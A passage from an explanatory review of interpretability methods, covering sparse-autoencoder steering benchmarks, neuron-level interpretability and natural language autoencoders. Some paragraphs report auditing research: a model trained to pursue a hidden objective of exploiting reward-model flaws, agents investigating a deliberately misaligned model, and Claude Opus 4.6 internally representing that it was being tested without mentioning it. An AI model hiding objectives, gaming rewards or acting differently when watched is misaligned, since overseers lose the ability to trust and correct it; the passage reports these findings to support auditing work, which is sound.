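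The poor result may be partly due to which latents the benchmark used. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it, and found that few do both well. A latent chosen by reading the text that activates it may therefore be bad for steering. When Arad and colleagues dropped latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled data.

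The labels may also have been wrong. AxBench relied on descriptions that language models had written for public dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these with the tags that users attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They scored how well each latent matched each tag with a modified F1:

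2TP/(2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP counts the tagged posts that the latent identifies, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is, and with their settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball", and a latent identifies 80 of them with 20 false alarms. Its ordinary F1 is 0.8, but its modified score is only 0.42. The heavy penalty on false alarms favours a high threshold, so the latent has to be active through much of a post, not just on a passing mention.

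Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on Arad and colleagues' output score, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents.

In tests on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, steering with latents selected using tags from several forums worked about as well as the published LoRA result, though prompting still worked better. Selecting latents only by their match with the tags worked almost as well as also using the output score. This surprised the researchers, because a latent that correlates with baseball doesn't necessarily make the model write about baseball.

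The comparison with LoRA is not entirely even, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better with their simpler tags than with the public descriptions, so LoRA might have too. But simpler tags can't account for the latents' whole gain, because the latents almost caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas latents with the public descriptions had been far behind it.

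Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend using latents to control a model in practice. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage and see it mainly as a way to check a latent's label. They also note that prompting is a hard baseline to beat, because the model was trained to follow instructions.

With the same tags, a researcher could have steered without an autoencoder by calculating a difference in means:

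v = average activation vector with the concept − average activation vector without it

Adding v to the activations pushes the model towards the concept. This requires labelled texts but no further training. However, v also includes any other property that differs between the two groups. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the French vector was (3, 4) and the vector for a French sentence about a dog was (6, 1.75). If half of the French texts mention a dog and the English texts have neither property, so their vector is (0, 0), then v = (4.5, 2.88). Its dot product with the French direction is 5, as it should be, but its dot product with the dog direction is about 1.9. Steering with v would also make the model more likely to mention dogs. A dictionary with separate latents for French and dogs would avoid this problem.

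Despite this advantage, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method on a steering benchmark. CLaS-Bench, by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language while keeping the answer relevant. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 on the combined measure when it used raw activation vectors and 42.3 when it used a sparse autoencoder.

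Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against blaming the dictionary for the 42-point gap. The best raw direction came from layer 20 and the best autoencoder direction from layer 25, and the two methods did not have the same layers to choose from. The result therefore shows only that one complete procedure beat another. To isolate the dictionary's effect, researchers would have to compare both methods at the same layer and select the settings in the same way.

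### Looking for something without a label

The comparisons so far all start from a known concept. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this is the wrong use for sparse autoencoders, because a researcher who knows the concept can train a probe for it directly. Autoencoders can instead supply thousands of candidate concepts before the researcher has chosen one.

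Suppose a publisher wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks than others. A researcher can encode the headlines with a sparse autoencoder, find the latents whose activity best predicts clicks, and read their descriptions. Each description suggests a hypothesis, such as that headlines containing a question get more clicks. Without the autoencoder, the researcher would have to think of hypotheses first, or ask a language model to propose some, and then label the headlines for each one.

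The researcher still has to check the promising latents on headlines that weren't used to select them. If 16,384 latents had no relation to clicks, about 820 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

The same reasoning applies to a search for unwanted behaviour in a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to produce whatever was known to be overrated by the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, misleading prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only exchange messages with the model.

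Latents can help in such an investigation because auditors do not have to guess the objective in advance. They can see which latents are active when the model behaves oddly, read their descriptions and look for the training documents that activate them. The game showed that sparse autoencoders can be part of a successful audit, but it did not measure how much they contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the reward model's flaws, so a well-chosen text search could have revealed the objective without an autoencoder.

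Sparse autoencoders are also useful for scientific models, because experts may not know which properties a model has learned. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, which predicts the structure of proteins bound to smaller molecules, called ligands, and how strongly they bind.

Boltz-2 keeps one vector for each token and another for each pair of tokens. A complex with 500 tokens therefore has 250,000 pair vectors, too many to give each its own readable code. Migliorini and colleagues first summarised each token's role in all its pairs, using a method related to principal component analysis. They added this summary to the token's vector and trained an autoencoder whose latents reconstruct both kinds of vector.

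They then compared the latents with annotations from UniProt, a public protein database. They chose the best latent for each annotation on one set of proteins and tested it on another. One latent detected the active sites of proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins, with an F1 of 0.93. Another detected disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a protein, with an F1 of 0.79. In the better of the two layers, 29% of the annotations had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 when the researchers scored every token separately.

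The corresponding figure for individual neurons was 0.8%, but those neurons came from a different model, ESM2. The comparison can't separate the effect of the autoencoder from the differences between the models. UniProt provides the labels, so a researcher could also train an ordinary probe on Boltz-2 for each annotation.

To search for new properties, Migliorini and colleagues used Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. They took each latent's highest value in a complex and fitted a weighted sum of these values to the predictions for 980 complexes. An L1 penalty on the weights set most of them to zero. The remaining 291 latents, out of 16,384, explained about 53% of the variance in the predictions for a separate set of complexes.

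Most of the ten most influential latents in each layer were active on ligands, for which annotations are scarce, and the researchers could not say what these latents represent. The method therefore produced a short list of latents for chemists to examine rather than a finding about chemistry. A regression on Boltz-2's raw activations might predict binding equally well, but it would return a weight for every coordinate instead of a short list. Any explanation of the latents would also be about Boltz-2's predictions, which may differ from how strongly the molecules bind.

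### Reading the network's own neurons

A network's neurons are available without training a dictionary. In the early comparisons by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, latents were much easier to interpret than neurons, but in 2026 several groups studied neurons again with newer models and better tools.

Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as latents do. They used gradient-based attribution to trace circuits made of neurons, including one for subject-verb agreement, a task that researchers had earlier analysed with sparse feature circuits. Because the network itself computes with neurons, this analysis doesn't need the trained dictionaries and extra nodes for reconstruction errors that latents require.

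The neurons in most current language models differ from the simple ReLU neurons of the first section. Each one has two sets of input weights, g and u, and multiplies their results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, defined as SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). It is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2, the activation a is about 7.9. If u · x is −2, a is about −7.9. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the magnitude of a is only about 0.1 whether u · x is 2 or −2.

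The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream, just as a transcoder latent adds its value times its decoder direction. But a can be strongly negative, and then the neuron adds a vector pointing in the opposite direction to w. Researchers therefore treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as two poles, which may have different meanings.

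In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can read most neurons directly. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and what one counts as a single job.

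Cammarata helped establish the opposite view. In 2020 he and other researchers described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape description is useful because it predicts which other images should activate the neuron and which should not, rather than only explaining the cats and cars after the fact.

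He attributes much of what remains hard to interpret in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, leaving its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. Superposition would lead one to expect them to combine unrelated things, but they did not.

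For language models, his main explanation is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic. Whether it counts as polysemantic also depends on how broadly one defines what it detects. If a description were broad enough to cover all three uses, a reader could not tell from it which other phrases activate the neuron.

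IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that people who understand part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they have found everything, and that a harmless-looking neuron may do something else in combination with others.

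As thezvi points out, the 90% estimate also can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 1.7% for the share of readable neurons. The 1.7% comes from the GPT-2 explanations described in the first section, part of a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, and depends on how well each explanation predicted a neuron's activity. The 90% is for a much newer model and relies on a judgement about whether a neuron has one main function.

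A second audit removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata randomly sampled 500 neurons from the same GPT-2 model and now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points, so most of the increase can't come from the choice of model or from sampling. It could come from better tools, a more generous standard or both.

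Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results are not a direct check of the 90% estimate. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only some of its MLPs.

They first tested whether the weak activations matter. On each pass through the network, they set the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A researcher can therefore focus on the strongest activations without losing much of the model's average performance. This does not fully answer Nanda's worry about completeness, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens would barely affect the average loss.

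Tigges and colleagues then looked at how each neuron interacts with the neurons before and after it. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some remained polysemantic. Defining modes this way is stricter than asking whether a neuron's activating texts seem to share a theme, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron.

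Research agents based on language models ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because random text contains few near misses. A more demanding test removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

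A neuron may look polysemantic because researchers have examined only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases its output adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron did not mention the name.

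In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, which is closer to what researchers usually mean by polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on the same kinds of task as latents. They selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Seeing which neurons behaved differently from those in the original model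 also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

Neurons compare with trained classifiers much as latents do. Classifiers have the advantage when labels exist, and ready-made units are more useful when they don't. Using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, and it avoids the information lost in a dictionary's reconstructions. But neurons still need descriptions, and the network fixes their number, so a researcher can't get finer units as they could by training a wider dictionary.

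### A code made of sentences

With latents and neurons, researchers first obtain a unit and then try to describe it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combines the two steps by using the description as the autoencoder's code.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer plays the part of the encoder: it receives an activation vector h and writes a text. The reconstructor plays the part of the decoder, reading only this text and producing a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training tries to minimise the familiar error

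‖h − ĥ‖²

A sparse autoencoder can pass gradients from the reconstruction error back through its code. This does not work directly when the code is text, because words cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of text that led to accurate reconstructions.

The text is a bottleneck like the narrow codes of the early autoencoders, and it raises the same question about what the code means. A linear decoder can undo any invertible linear change to its code, and a verbalizer and a reconstructor could in principle develop a private language in which "harbour" stands for something unrelated to harbours. Both start as copies of a language model, which makes ordinary English their natural starting point, but minimizing reconstruction error does not by itself keep them using it.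 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful.

They nevertheless found that the explanations read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training for all three models they tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For example, the explanations could mention a user's occupation when the context implied it.

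Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The explanations helped to diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours and pointed to cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answer. Someone looking for this with a probe would need to suspect it first and collect labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder would need to have a suitable latent, and someone would have to notice it among thousands of others.

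Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an automated benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines and could succeed without the misaligned model's training data. In the 2025 auditing game, the successful teams could search their model's training data. This difference is important because an outside auditor may have access to a model's weights but not to its training data.

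The explanations may contain invented details, because a false statement raises the training error only if it makes the reconstruction worse. For example, if an activation vector comes from a story about a dog in Lyon and the vectors for French cities are similar, "a dog in Paris" may give almost as accurate a reconstruction as the correct text. The verbalizer is also a language model and can add details that merely sound likely. The label on a sparse autoencoder latent can be misleading too, but a researcher can test it on thousands of other texts where the latent is active. An explanation written for one activation vector has no such set of texts to test it on.

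Producing an explanation also takes a lot of computation. A sparse autoencoder encodes a vector in a single step, whereas the verbalizer generates a whole passage. At 100 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 1,000-token conversation would require generating 100,000 tokens. The method is therefore better suited to examining selected tokens than to scanning large amounts of text. In their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt, to check what the explanations suggested.
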